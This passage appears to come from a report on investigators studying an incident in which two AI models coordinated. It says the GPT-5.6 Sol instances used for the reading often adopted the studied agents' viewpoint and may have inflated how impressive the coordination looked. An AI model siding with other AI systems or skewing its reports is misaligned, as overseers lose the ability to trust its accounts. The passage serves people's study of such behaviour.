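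Wijk and colleagues also had to rely on instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident, for most of the reading. These instances often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were studying, and the investigators worry that the instances made the coordination look more impressive than it was. A more direct test would give the research model the same messages with and without the language of a collective, but OpenAI has deactivated that model and cut off its own researchers' access to it.
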